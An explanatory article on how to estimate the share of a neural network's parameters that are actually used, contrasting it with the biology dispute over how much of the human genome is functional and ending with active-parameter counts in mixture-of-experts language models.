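# Estimating the functionally used fraction of a neural network's parameters

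## Parameters, and four ways to count the used ones

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training sets their values by running the network on examples, measuring the error, and shifting every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. A toy network may have a dozen weights, and the largest language models have a trillion or more. The used fraction of a network is the share of its weights that serve a function after training. Published estimates range from a few per cent to nearly all, mostly because researchers define "used" differently. Differing definitions of "functional" have similarly led biologists to put the functional share of the human genome at both 80 per cent and about 10 per cent.

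### What the weights do

Networks compute in layers of units, also known as neurons. Hidden units are those between the input and the output. A unit multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products together with one further weight (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. The formula is a = g(W·x + b), where x is the incoming numbers, W the unit's weights, b the bias, g the nonlinear function, and a the result, called the unit's activation. *Detecting Dead Weights and Units in Neural Networks* (Evci, 2018) uses much the same formula. A common choice for g is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A unit fires, or is active, on an input when its activation is not zero.

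Two hidden units can determine whether exactly one of two inputs is 1, which a single unit cannot do. In a solution from Wellesley College lecture slides, one hidden unit computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂), the other computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), and the output is the first activation minus twice the second. For inputs 1 and 0, the activations are 1 and 0, and the output is 1. For inputs 1 and 1, they are 2 and 1, and the output is 2 − 2 = 0. This network has nine weights if the biases count, and two of the nine are zero, so even here, anyone counting the weights in use has to decide which ones to count.

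A language model is a network that takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which each layer has a block of ordinary units and a set of attention heads. The units work on one token position at a time, while *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) describes the heads as transferring information between positions.

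Lecture slides from Vassar College (2025) describe a head as computing three vectors at each position: a query, a key and a value. The head compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and earlier ones, and turns the similarities into fractions that add up to 1. It then multiplies each value by its fraction and outputs the sum. The fractions change with the text, so they are not parameters. A head's parameters are in four matrices, three that produce the queries, keys and values and one that writes the result back. If each token's vector has 768 numbers and the head works with 64, each matrix has 768 × 64 entries, and the head has 196,608 weights, not counting any biases.

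Training also needs a single number, called the loss, to measure how wrong the network is. For a language model, the loss at one position is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. The model's loss on a text is the average over all positions, in nats. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one quarter has a loss of ln 4, about 1.39 nats. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, so this model has a perplexity of 4, the same as if it picked evenly among four tokens. Lower values are better, but they can be compared fairly only between models that divide text into tokens in the same way.

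### Taking parts out

Ablation means removing a part of a trained network, or replacing its value, to see what changes. The simplest version sets activations to zero. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) describes zeroing the activations of chosen neurons in a language model at every token position except the first, while leaving all other neurons unchanged. Zeroing one neuron removes the effect of the weights leading into it and of the whole row of the next matrix that its activation would normally multiply.

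The same operation works on a single weight. Evci calls the loss after setting a weight to zero, minus the loss before, the weight's saliency. If the saliency is negative, the network has a lower loss without the weight.

Pruning sets many weights to zero while trying to keep performance within some tolerance, and the choice of tolerance can determine how many weights count as used. *D^2Prune* (2026) reports results for LLaMA-2-7B, a language model from Meta with about seven billion weights. The model's perplexity is 5.12 with every weight in place, 6.52 after a pruning method called SparseGPT removes half of them, and 102.43 after it removes 80 per cent. These correspond to losses of 1.63, 1.87 and 4.63 nats. Half of the weights therefore count as dispensable if the tolerance is a quarter of a nat, but these figures don't support that conclusion if no increase in loss is allowed.

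### Why anyone wants the number

The oldest practical reason for counting used parameters is compression. In *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks*, Han, Tran and colleagues (2015) wanted to reduce the energy that networks use. On the hardware they considered, fetching one 32-bit number from main memory took 640 picojoules, compared with 0.9 for an addition. A network with a billion connections that runs 20 times a second would therefore draw 12.8 watts for memory access alone, far too much for a phone. They cut AlexNet, an image classifier, from 61 million weights to 6.7 million without losing accuracy, but they retrained the remaining weights during the process. The smaller number therefore measures how many weights are enough for the task, which may differ from how many the original network used, although the difference hardly matters for compression.

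The computation needed per token also explains why some developers give two sizes for one model. Mistral AI's documentation page *Mistral Large 4* (2026) lists 1.05 trillion total parameters and 52 billion active ones for the language model of that name. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which sorts many of its weights into groups and runs only a few groups for each token. The active share is about 5 per cent. This is not a used fraction, because the next token may go to different groups, and the active share alone can't show how many of the trillion weights matter over a whole book.

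Counting the used parameters also matters for mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the mechanisms behind a network's decisions. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) lists among the field's goals monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous reasoning, modifying their internal mechanisms, and predicting what they will do in new situations. The amount of work this involves depends on how much there is to explain. If 95 per cent of a trillion weights were inert, meaning that they had no effect on the output for any input in the stated set, researchers would have 50 billion weights to explain instead of a trillion. It is less clear how to divide that work into parts. The paper points out that single neurons and attention heads often respond to several unrelated things, so a count of active neurons may be a poor guide to the number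 of mechanisms.

Suppose a researcher has traced how a model closes its brackets and found the few dozen parts involved. The remaining parts may be idle, or they may do things that nobody has looked at. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) splits the weights of a small language model (67 million parameters) into many simple pieces that must add up to the original weights, with an extra component to take up any difference. This ensures that no weight is left out unnoticed, so researchers can at least ask what share of the network an explanation covers.

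Bushnaq and colleagues assume that a typical network does not use all its mechanisms on every input, and they describe two ways a weight can be idle. The unit it feeds may not fire, so nothing passes on. Or the weight may belong to a set that responds only to certain patterns of activation, and when those patterns are absent, the products of weights and activations add up to zero. In both cases, the weight may still be essential on other inputs.

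### Eight units, worked by hand

A network small enough to check on paper illustrates all of this. It has four binary inputs (a, b, c and e), eight hidden units and three binary outputs. Inputs a, b and e are each 1 half the time, independently of one another. Input c is 1 in only one of every 1,000 examples. A unit that copies an input has activation 1 when that input is 1 and 0 otherwise, and ablating a unit fixes its activation at 0.

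- Output one is yes if A1 + A2 is at least 1.
- Output two is yes if E + B-plus − B-minus is at least 1.
- Output three is yes if C is at least 1.

B-plus and B-minus always have the same activation, so they cancel, and the intact network outputs a, e and c. The table shows the wiring, and its last column shows the damage from removing each unit while keeping the other seven.

| Unit | Copies | Feeds | Inputs with a wrong output after removal |
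|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | a | output one | none |
| A2 | a | output one | none |
| B-plus | b | output two (added) | 25% |
| B-minus | b | output two (subtracted) | 25% |
| C | c | output three | 0.1% |
| D | nothing; never fires | no effect | none |
| E | e | output two (added) | 50% |
| F | b | nothing | none |

**Seven of the 8 units (87.5 per cent) are active at least once** when the network is run on all 16 combinations of its four yes/no inputs. A1 and A2 fire when a is 1; B-plus, B-minus and F when b is 1; C when c is 1; and E when e is 1. Only D never fires. The count includes F, although F has no route to any output. Han and colleagues note that in real networks, too, a neuron without outgoing connections contributes nothing to the loss. The count also depends on which inputs are tested. Someone who tries 100 random inputs instead of all the combinations has a nine in ten chance of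 never seeing c equal 1, and would then report 6 of 8.

**Removing a unit changes an output for 4 of the 8 units.** Removing A1 changes nothing, because A2 still brings the sum to 1 whenever a is 1. The same is true of removing A2, so neither counts. Without B-plus, output two turns from yes to no when b and e are both 1, because the sum is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. Without B-minus, it turns from no to yes when b is 1 and e is 0, because the sum is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1. Without E, the sum is always 0, so output two is wrong whenever e is 1. Without C, output three is wrong whenever c is 1. Removing D or F changes nothing. The units that count are therefore B-plus, B-minus, E and C, or 50 per cent.

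The list is odd because it includes B-plus and B-minus, which achieve nothing together, and leaves out A1 and A2, which produce output one. A1 and A2 are redundant because either can supply the other's effect, but removing both makes output one wrong half the time. Evci warns about this weakness in one-at-a-time scores, which treat weights as independent even though removing one can change the scores of the rest. Here, removing B-minus repairs the damage done by removing B-plus.

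**Three of the eight units (37.5 per cent) are enough to produce every output.** If we keep A1, E and C and delete the other five, output one follows A1, output two follows E, and output three follows C, so the outputs are correct for all 16 input combinations. Two units are not enough, because the outputs depend on three different inputs and no unit carries more than one of them. A2, E and C would work just as well, so the number of units needed is definite, but there is no fact about whether A1 is one of them.

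**Units that suffice for 99 per cent of inputs: 2 of 8.** If we allow errors on up to 1 per cent of inputs, we can delete C too. Output three is then always no, which is wrong only when c is 1, so A1 and E give all three outputs correctly on 99.9 per cent of inputs. One unit alone would get output one or output two wrong half the time, so the share is 25 per cent. This count can exclude a unit that is rarely needed but important, such as one that triggers a fire alarm.

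Each of these counts pools many inputs, and the number needed for a single input is smaller still. When a is 1 and e and c are 0, A1 alone gives the right outputs, and when all inputs are 0, no unit is needed. The average is almost exactly one unit in eight. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports a search of this kind on real language models, for the smallest set of components that reproduces a single prediction when everything else at that token position is set to zero. The sets it found had between two and 21 components, out of tens of thousands, and random sets of the same size never reproduced the prediction. This range excludes some predictions for which the search ran out of rounds before it found a sufficient set. It also doesn't measure how many components the model needs in all, since another prediction may depend on a different set.

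So one person can report that the eight-unit network uses 87.5 per cent of its units and another that it uses 25 per cent, and both can be right. An engineer who wants a smaller network needs only the three units, but someone who wants to explain how the original network runs also has to account for the spare copy of a and the pair that cancels. A percentage is incomplete without the kind of part counted, the test for "used", the inputs and the tolerance.

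## How biologists reached 80 per cent and 10 per cent for the same genome

A genome is an organism's complete DNA, written in four chemical letters. Each of the two copies in a human cell has about three billion letters, or base pairs, and less than 2 per cent of them specify proteins. Biologists have long argued about how much of the rest has a function.

### Onions, lungfish and junk

Palazzo and Gregory (2014), in *The Case for Junk DNA*, report that genome sizes vary among animals by 7,000-fold or more, with no clear relation to how complex the animals are. If most DNA were useful to its owner, one would expect more complex organisms to have more of it. A pufferfish has an eighth as much DNA as a human, and a lungfish has about 40 times as much as a human. Yet the pufferfish has roughly as many protein-coding genes as a human, and Doolittle and Brunet (2017), in *On causal roles and selected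 effects*, doubt that humans need all their additional DNA just to regulate a similar set of genes.

The geneticist Susumu Ohno popularized the term "junk DNA" in 1972, applying it to the remains of duplicated genes. When a cell accidentally copies a gene, one copy can keep performing the original function, so mutations in the other do no harm. Occasionally the spare copy becomes a new gene, but usually a mutation breaks it and it stays in the genome. Biologists soon extended the term to other DNA that is of no use to the organism. Much of this consists of transposable elements, stretches of DNA that can copy themselves to new places. They make up between half and two thirds of the human genome, and mutations have disabled the vast majority of them. Doolittle and Brunet attribute their abundance to their ability to copy themselves, which can spread them whether or not the organism benefits.

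Gregory turned the comparison of sizes into what he calls the onion test. An onion has about 16 billion base pairs, five times as many as a human. Anyone who proposes a use for most human DNA, such as regulating genes or protecting them against mutations, should be able to explain why an onion needs five times as much DNA. Mattick and Dinger (2013), in *The extent of functionality in the human genome*, reply that some organisms have large genomes because they carry extra sets of chromosomes. This explains some large genomes but not the onion's, because onions have the usual two sets. The onion's close relatives also differ more than fourfold in genome size for reasons other than extra chromosome sets.

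Koonin (2016), in *Splendor and misery of adaptation*, uses a rule from population genetics to explain why natural selection leaves so much junk DNA in place. The fate of a mutation depends on the effective population size (roughly, how many individuals pass on their genes) multiplied by the proportion by which the mutation changes its carrier's fitness, meaning its expected number of offspring. Selection determines the outcome if the product is well above 1, and chance does if it is below 1. Suppose an extra stretch of DNA reduces its carrier's fitness by one part in 100,000. In bacteria with an effective population of a billion, the product is 10,000, and selection removes the stretch. In an animal with an effective population of 10,000, the product is 0.1, and the stretch can spread by chance. This fits the fact that most bacteria have very little junk DNA.

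### What ENCODE measured

The Encyclopedia of DNA Elements (ENCODE) is a project to map the functional parts of the human genome. *An Integrated Encyclopedia of DNA Elements in the Human Genome* (ENCODE Project Consortium, 2012) analysed 1,640 datasets covering 147 cell types. It counted a stretch of DNA as functional if it encoded a defined product, such as a protein, or displayed a "reproducible biochemical signature".

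Several kinds of signature come from how cells copy, regulate and package DNA. Cells copy DNA into RNA, a related molecule, as the first step in making a protein, but they also copy much DNA that specifies no protein. Proteins called transcription factors attach to DNA and turn genes up or down. DNA winds around other proteins, called histones, which carry chemical marks that differ between active and silent regions. Where the DNA is packed loosely, enzymes can reach it easily, and biologists call these regions open chromatin.

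| Evidence | Share of the genome |
|---|---|
| RNA copies, or known gene segments | 62% |
| Histone marks | 56.1% |
| Open chromatin | 15.2% |
| Regions where transcription factors bind | 8.1% |
| Precise binding sequences or protein footprints only | 8.5% |
| Any ENCODE element | 80.4% |

The rows overlap, since the first two alone add up to 118 per cent. A base pair counted if it had one signature in one type of cell, so each further experiment could raise the total but not lower it. The consortium thought its figures must be underestimates because it had not examined every type of cell. That reasoning is right if every signature marks a function, but if some are noise, further experiments will also add noise.

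Much of the 80 per cent comes from the two broadest kinds of evidence, RNA and broad histone marks. Without them, the share falls to 44.2 per cent, and open chromatin and transcription factor binding together cover 19.4 per cent. The strictest count, 8.5 per cent, is close to the estimate of ENCODE's critics, but the two figures may not refer to the same DNA. Depending on the dataset, between 17 and 90 per cent of the binding sites and open regions showed no sign that selection had preserved them across mammals.

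### Whether activity is function

Sean Eddy, Dan Graur, W. Ford Doolittle and other biologists soon attacked the 80 per cent figure. They pointed out, among other things, that although known genes have certain biochemical signatures, DNA with those signatures is not necessarily functional. If 10 per cent of the genome were functional, and all of that 10 per cent were active, only one in eight of the base pairs ENCODE found active would be functional, even if all its measurements were correct.

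There are good reasons to expect noise. Palazzo and Gregory point out that cells can start making RNA at random sequences. Most of the RNA from between genes breaks down almost at once, and most kinds average less than one copy per cell. The ENCODE scientists Kellis, Wold and colleagues (2014) give a similar example in *Defining functional DNA elements in the human genome*. The transcription factor GATA1 has to bind at certain places for red blood cells to develop properly, but it also binds at many others where nobody has detected any function.

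The critics also objected to how ENCODE used the word "function", which has two main senses in the philosophy of biology. A part's selected-effect function is the effect that explains why selection kept it. Its causal-role function is what it contributes to a capacity of some system, whatever its history. Doolittle, Brunet and colleagues (2014) illustrate the difference with the heart in *Distinguishing between “Function” and “Effect” in Genome Biology*. Selection kept hearts because they pump blood. Their thumping helps doctors make a diagnosis, so it has a causal role there, but it doesn't explain why animals have hearts. Similarly, certain repeated DNA sequences cause Huntington's disease, but nobody thinks selection kept them for that reason.

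Doolittle and Brunet ask separately whether DNA has any detectable effect beyond being there, whether this effect now helps the organism survive and reproduce, and whether past selection for that help put the DNA there or shaped its sequence. They believe ENCODE addressed only the first question. The three questions can have different answers for the same DNA. Suppose one gene makes a toxin and another neutralises it. Deleting the antidote gene harms the organism, but deleting both does no harm, much as with B-plus and B-minus in the eight-unit network. If the toxin evolved after the antidote, selection may never have favoured the antidote for this effect, even though the organism now depends on it.

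The philosopher Robert Cummins defended the causal-role account in 1975, arguing that a part's function is what it contributes to a capacity one wants to explain. Identifying such a function doesn't require knowing the part's evolutionary history. William Harvey worked out that the heart pumps blood more than two centuries before Darwin published his theory. Medicine often needs the same kind of knowledge, since someone who treats a disease wants to know which DNA contributes to it, whether or not selection ever favoured that DNA. Doolittle and colleagues accept that developmental biology and disease research depend on such reasoning. They say that its defenders know the danger of defining the system too broadly, and have relied on biologists' common sense to avoid it. But a causal-role claim has to specify a capacity, and showing that cells copy some DNA into RNA doesn't identify one, so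 the 80 per cent figure seems too generous even in this sense of function.

Kellis and colleagues defend ENCODE's methods by arguing that there is no universal definition of function and that each kind of evidence has limitations. Genetic evidence comes from changing DNA and looking for consequences. Many biologists consider it the gold standard, but it can miss effects that occur only in rare cells or unusual environments, and a deletion may have no effect because another part of the genome does the same job. Evolutionary evidence comes from DNA that selection has preserved. Biologists can use it without knowing what the DNA does, but it can't detect functions that are new in humans. Biochemical evidence shows where in the genome activity occurs and in which cells, but a biochemical signature may be a consequence of function rather than its cause.

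They conclude that biochemical signatures alone do not prove function, and that a lack of conservation does not disprove it. Doolittle and colleagues complained that this reconciles the methods without settling what "function" means. The complaint is fair, but agreeing on a definition would not remove the methods' limitations. Someone who counts only selected effects as functions must still find a way to detect them.

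### Letters that selection has preserved

Mutations occur throughout the genome, and selection tends to remove the harmful ones. DNA with a function that depends on its sequence should therefore change more slowly over millions of years than DNA where mutations make no difference. To measure this, researchers align the genomes of several species and compare the rate of change with that of a neutral reference, often the remains of ancient transposable elements.

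A simplified calculation shows how this becomes a percentage. Suppose that two species have the same letter at 60 per cent of the neutral positions and at 62 per cent of all positions. If functional positions never change, the functional share f must satisfy

0.62 = f × 1 + (1 − f) × 0.60,

which gives f = 0.02 / 0.40, or 5 per cent. If functional positions match only 90 per cent of the time, the answer rises to 6.7 per cent. And if some of the reference DNA is in fact functional, so that truly neutral positions match 58 per cent of the time, then f is 9.5 per cent even with functional positions that never change. Real studies use many species and more elaborate models, but they have to make the same choices.

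Mattick and Dinger argue that it is circular to assume that old transposable elements do nothing and then use them as the reference for showing that most of the genome does nothing. They also argue that regulatory DNA can change its sequence more freely than genes can without losing its function. Comparisons across mammals usually put the functional share of the genome at about 5 per cent. Kellis and colleagues describe estimates of between 12 and 15 per cent that use other references or allow for functional DNA that appears in one lineage and disappears in another.

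Galeota-Sprung, Sniegowski and Ewens (2020), in *Mutational Load and the Functional Fraction of the Human Genome*, give a range of 3 to 15 per cent across such studies. Rands and colleagues (2014) estimated the share at 8.2 per cent. Christmas, Kaplow and colleagues (2023), in *Evolutionary constraint and innovation across hundreds of placental mammals*, made a much larger comparison, of 240 mammals, and found that at least 10.7 per cent of the human genome is unusually well conserved.

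Comparing mammals reveals little about some human DNA because it is too young. The ENCODE consortium examined 104 million non-repetitive base pairs that occur only in primates, and 65 per cent of them lay in the elements it had identified. New variants in those elements tended to be rarer among humans than expected by chance, which suggests that selection is removing some of them. But this is an average over many sites, so a minority of functional sites could produce it. If 80 per cent of the genome is functional rather than 10, every comparison so far must have missed most functional DNA. Koonin calls function without conservation over appreciable periods a contradiction in terms, though this allows for functions that evolved recently.

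### The burden of harmful mutations

Another argument for a low figure starts from the number of new mutations each child inherits. The more of the genome is functional, the more of these mutations are harmful, and a species can tolerate only a limited number of harmful mutations. Biologists call the loss of fitness they cause the mutational load.

Galeota-Sprung and colleagues put the chance of a mutation at about 1.2 in 100 million per base pair per generation, and the share of mutations at functional positions that are harmful at around 40 per cent. These values give about five harmful mutations per billion functional base pairs. A person's two copies of the genome have 6.4 billion base pairs, so a child has on average 32f new harmful mutations, where f is the functional share. That is 1.6 mutations if f is 5 per cent and 25.6 if f is 80 per cent.

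In the standard model, harmful mutations build up until selection removes them as fast as they arise. The average person's fitness is then e^(−32f) times that of someone with no harmful mutations. The formula doesn't depend on how harmful each mutation is, because a milder one persists longer and so affects more people.

Graur (2017), in *An Upper Limit on the Functional Fraction of the Human Genome*, reasoned that people must have enough children to make up for this loss, an average of e^(32f) per adult. He took 1.8 children per adult, or 3.6 per couple, as the historical maximum. With the values above, 32f can be at most ln 1.8, about 0.59, so f is at most about 2 per cent. If 80 per cent of the genome were functional, each adult would need about 130 billion children. Graur's own limit was just under a quarter of the genome, according to Nautilus' *The Complex Truth About ‘Junk DNA’* (2021).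 Halving the mutation rate used in the calculation doubles the limit.

Galeota-Sprung and colleagues reply that the person with no harmful mutations, the argument's standard of comparison, does not exist. If f is again 5 per cent, and a mutation reduces fitness by half a per cent on one copy of the genome or 1 per cent on both, the average person carries about 320 harmful mutations. The chance of carrying none is e^(−320). The standard deviation is the square root of 320, about 18. They assume that the luckiest person in a billion is five standard deviations below the average and so has about 89 fewer mutations, though six would be closer for a billion people and changes the result little. At half a per cent each, this person's fitness is e^(89 × 0.005), about 1.56 times the average, where the older calculation required 4.95.

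The general formula is e^(5√(nus)), where n is the number of functional positions in one copy of the genome, u is the rate of harmful mutation per position and s is the loss of fitness from a mutation on both copies. For a genome that is 80 per cent functional, it gives an advantage of about sixfold if s is 1 per cent and 1.8-fold if s is 0.1 per cent. A sixfold advantage is far more plausible than 130 billion children, though it may still be hard to believe.

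Mutational load seems to be weak evidence against a high figure, at least until biologists know more about how harmful a typical mutation is. Galeota-Sprung and colleagues don't argue for 80 per cent in their reply. They take no position on the true share and consider many of the criticisms of ENCODE well founded.

Palazzo and Gregory use a simpler version of the argument. Each person has 70 to 150 new mutations, of which an estimated 2.1 to 10 are harmful, from which they infer that at most 10 per cent of the genome is functional. This inference assumes that every mutation in functional DNA is harmful. If only 40 per cent are, then 10 harmful mutations out of 100 would imply that 25 per cent of the genome is functional.

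### Deleting genes and adding meaningless DNA

Removing DNA is a more direct test and the closest counterpart to ablation. Baker's yeast has about 6,000 genes, and researchers have made strains that each lack one of them. Only about a fifth of the genes are essential when the yeast grows in a rich medium without stress. Hillenmeyer, Fung and colleagues (2008), in *The Chemical Genomic Portrait of Yeast*, ran 1,144 tests on such strains, many of them with drugs or other stresses, and found a measurable effect on growth for 97 per cent of the deletions. Part of this gap comes from counting slower growth as well as death, but much of it comes from the conditions, because a gene that seems useless in a rich medium may be necessary when food is short or a poison is present.

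These percentages refer to genes, and yeast has little DNA between its genes, so we can't use them to estimate how much of the human genome is junk. *An Evolutionary Classification of Genomic Function* (Graur, Zheng and Azevedo, 2015) describes a more relevant experiment, in which researchers deleted 2.36 million base pairs from the mouse genome and could not tell the resulting animals from their littermates by form, growth, fertility or lifespan. But the deleted DNA was less than a thousandth of the genome, and the mice lived in a laboratory. Kellis and colleagues also note that deleting DNA that evolution has strongly conserved sometimes has no visible effect.

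ENCODE did not compare its measurements with those from DNA that could not have a function. Eddy (2013), in *The ENCODE project: missteps overshadowing a success*, proposed such a comparison as a thought experiment. Researchers would put a few million base pairs of random DNA into a human cell, repeat ENCODE's measurements on it, and see how much of it looked functional. He expected cells to copy random DNA into RNA and proteins to bind to it. If so, such activity would be weak evidence of function.

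Researchers have since done versions of this, with mixed results. In *Regulatory activity is the default DNA state in eukaryotes*, Luthra, Jensen and colleagues (2024) studied yeast cells containing DNA that had not evolved in yeast, and found that the cells copied more than 99 per cent of it into RNA. Their computer predictions for human cells suggested that biochemical marks would be common on randomised DNA too, although very high activity would be rare. In *Synthetic reversed sequences reveal default genomic states*, Camellato, Brosh and colleagues (2024) reversed the order of the letters in a human gene and its surroundings, 101,000 base pairs in all, which preserves the overall composition but destroys the information. The reversed DNA was widely active in yeast but silent in mouse stem cells, where it carried marks typical of repressed DNA.

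Eddy's prediction holds in yeast, but the mouse result counts against a simple version of it in mammals, where meaningless DNA may be silent by default. The mouse experiment covered only one sequence in one type of cell. Even if such DNA is silent in mammals, active human DNA need not serve the organism. Transposable elements carry their own genes and control sequences, and Doolittle and Brunet explain that these evolved to help the elements spread.

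### Literal, indifferent, junk and garbage

A stretch of DNA may be useful even if its exact sequence doesn't matter. Graur and colleagues therefore divide the genome into four classes by selected effect. The classes differ in how changing the sequence and deleting the whole stretch each affect the organism's fitness.

| Class | If letters change | If the stretch disappears | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
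| Literal DNA | Usually falls | Falls | Protein-coding genes |
| Indifferent DNA | No effect | Falls | Spacers between other sequences |
| Junk DNA | No effect | No effect | Most broken gene copies |
| Garbage DNA | May rise | Rises | Harmful DNA that selection has not yet removed |

Junk DNA sometimes acquires a use, and a mutation can turn useful DNA into garbage DNA. Graur and colleagues insist that only present function counts, so the few transposable elements that have become useful to the organism don't make the others functional.

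Conservation and mutational load can only detect literal DNA, because both depend on what happens when letters change. An estimate of 10 per cent from these methods therefore doesn't tell us how much DNA is indifferent, meaning that its presence matters but its sequence doesn't. That amount could in principle be large. Species with more DNA tend to have larger nuclei and cells, and some biologists believe that selection acts on the amount of DNA for this reason. Graur and colleagues class the DNA missing from the mice as junk, but removing a thousandth of a genome is a weak test of whether its bulk matters. The onion test seems a better objection to a bulk role for most human DNA, since biologists who propose one would still have to explain why similar species get by with such different amounts.

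### What is still in dispute

ENCODE's language has become more careful since 2012. In 2020, *Expanded encyclopaedias of DNA elements in the human and mouse genomes* defined functional elements as those that specify a molecular product or have biochemical activities "with mechanistic roles in gene or genome regulation". *Perspectives on ENCODE*, from the same year, describes nearly a million human sites as candidate elements that may help regulate genes. The critics have never claimed that all DNA outside the protein-coding genes is useless. Palazzo and Gregory list many exceptions, including sequences that control genes or protect the ends of chromosomes.

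Biologists broadly agree that biochemical and evolutionary evidence work best together. *Genetic effects of sequence-conserved enhancer-like elements on human complex traits* (2024) treats the two as complementary and notes that DNA with either kind of evidence helps to explain inherited differences between people. Combining them still requires a threshold. *A Statistical Framework to Predict Functional Non-Coding Regions in the Human Genome* (2015) used 22 kinds of data to estimate the probability that each position is functional. It classed 33.3 per cent of the genome as functional by counting every position with a probability above one half, and a stricter cutoff would have given a lower figure.

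The remaining disagreement is largely about what to assume when evidence is missing. Koonin wants biologists to presume that a sequence has no function until they find evidence of selection. *Genomic indicators of gene function*, a recent review of the evidence for human genes, likewise describes junk as the null hypothesis. Mattick and Dinger consider function much more widespread, and they don't accept low conservation as evidence against it. Koonin warns that presuming function sends researchers looking for roles that don't exist, while the geneticist Seth Cheetham told Nautilus that the junk label has discouraged people from checking for any function.

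## Stating exactly what is to be estimated

Biologists have reached conflicting figures even on questions much narrower than how much of the genome is functional. After a cell copies a gene into RNA, it cuts some stretches out of the copy and splices the remaining stretches (the exons) together. Parts of the exons' sequence help to control this splicing. Savisaar and Hurst (2017), in *Estimating the prevalence of functional exonic splice regulatory information*, compared two ways of estimating how much of the sequence does this. When experimenters changed letters in exons, between a fifth and more than 90 per cent of the positions they tested affected splicing. Comparisons between species suggested a much smaller role, with the need to preserve splicing signals reducing the rate at which exons evolve by only 1 to 4 per cent, counting only changes that leave the protein the same.

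Part of the gap comes from the choice of exons. Splicing signals cluster near the ends of exons, and the experiments often used short exons, where a larger share of the sequence lies near an end. But the two methods also measure different things, because a mutation can alter splicing without doing enough harm for selection to remove it. Estimates for neural networks can differ in the same way, so researchers need to define "used" before they measure it.

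### Six choices

The used fraction is the number of units that count as used divided by the total number in the network. A unit can be a weight, a neuron or any other stated part. The result depends on six choices: the criterion for "used", the unit, the inputs, the measure of performance, the tolerance, and what replaces a removed part.

Let N be the set of all n units. Let L(S) be the loss on the stated inputs when the network keeps the units in S and every other unit takes its replacement value. With a tolerance of t, there are four main criteria:

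- Active: the share of units with a non-zero activation on at least one of the inputs.
- Necessary alone: the share of units i for which L(N without i) − L(N) is greater than t.
- Part of a sufficient set: the size of the smallest S for which L(S) − L(N) is at most t, divided by n.
- Favoured by training: the share of units that pressure from the training loss holds in place.

Activity is the easiest criterion to measure, because it only requires running the network. If the replacement value is zero, it also gives an upper limit for the next two criteria, because removing units that were already at zero changes nothing and the active units are therefore always sufficient. Necessity is suited to finding what a single part contributes to the network as it stands, but it misses parts that have a backup. The smallest sufficient set is the natural choice for compression.

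Training pressure is the best criterion for explaining why a part is there, because a network may depend on a part that never improved it. Doolittle and colleagues describe how cells come to depend on such parts. If one molecule happens to mask the harm from mutations in another, those mutations can build up until the cell cannot do without the first molecule. Similarly, other weights in a network could adjust to a weight that has kept an arbitrary starting value.

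Whether to count weights or neurons also depends on the purpose. Counting weights shows how much memory a smaller network would need. Counting neurons is more useful for speed, because removing a whole neuron shortens the computation, while zeroing scattered weights may not. The used fraction can differ between the two counts, since a neuron with 768 incoming weights may depend on only ten of them.

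A unit can also be a direction, meaning a fixed pattern of changes to many weights. Matveev, Esser and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks*, trained small networks to imitate another network of known size. Until the trained network was as wide as the one it imitated, each extra neuron added 21 weights and about 10.8 directions needed for a given performance. Beyond that width, each extra neuron added only 1.7 such directions, but the number of weights that pruning had to keep still grew. An estimate based on weights would have missed most of this redundancy.

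Researchers who test only some of the units should choose them at random. In the splicing experiments, one group found that 6 of 8 positions (75 per cent) in an exon of the BRCA2 gene affected splicing, and another found 7 of 23 (30 per cent) in the same exon. Both groups had picked mutations from patients or families with a possible inherited disease, so neither figure is a fair estimate for the whole exon.

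The inputs can be a single prompt, a sample of ordinary text, or a collection that deliberately includes rare tasks. A single prompt is enough to explain one answer. Ordinary text shows what the network needs for typical work, but it may leave out important abilities. If a unit matters on one input in 1,000, a researcher needs about 3,000 random inputs to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one where it matters. If the unit matters on one input in a million, the researcher needs about three million.

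Performance can mean the loss, the score on a test, or how closely the output matches that of the original network. Loss works well for language models because it responds to small changes in every prediction, while a test score is closer to what users care about. Matveev and colleagues chose their directions by comparing the altered network's output with the original's. This comparison treats a weight that causes mistakes as important, because removing it changes the output, whereas a measure based on correct answers would treat the same weight as useless or harmful.

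A tolerance can be absolute, such as 0.05 nats, or relative to what the network gained from training. Relative tolerances can sound stricter than they are. Suppose training reduces a model's loss from 10.8 to 2.8 nats. A smaller version that keeps 95 per cent of this improvement has a loss of 3.2 nats and a perplexity about 50 per cent higher than the original's. A tolerance for one weight also differs from a tolerance for a whole set of weights, since many small losses can add up to a large one.

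Statistical significance is a poor substitute for a tolerance, because a large enough experiment can make almost any effect significant. Seven of the 11 splicing experiments that Savisaar and Hurst list did not define what counted as an altered splicing pattern, and several others relied mainly on statistical tests.

Finally, a weight might be replaced with zero, an average value, or its value before training. Setting it to zero tests whether the network needs the weight at all, while restoring its initial value tests whether the network needs the change made by training. Matveev and colleagues used zero in their imitation experiments and initial values in their experiments with images of handwritten digits. They did not retrain the networks for their main results. The definition should also specify whether the remaining weights can be retrained after the replacement, as they were when AlexNet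 was pruned.

### Used on this token, or on any token

Mixture-of-experts models show how much the choice of inputs matters. These models switch between groups of weights. Each group is a small network called an expert, and a router in each expert layer chooses which experts run. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026) describes a typical router, which multiplies the numbers that represent a token by a matrix to get a score for each expert. The model then runs only the few experts with the highest scores.

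In *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, Franzen (2026) reported that 49 billion of the trillion parameters in the October preview of Mistral Large 4 are active, slightly fewer than Mistral AI's documentation lists. The active share is about 5 per cent by either count. In GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller model from OpenAI, it is 17 per cent (3.6 billion out of 21 billion).

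The active share of parameters is usually higher than the share of experts that run, because parts such as attention run for every token. Mistral says Mistral Small 4 uses four of its 128 experts per token, or 3.1 per cent. But 6 billion of its 119 billion parameters are active, or 5 per cent.

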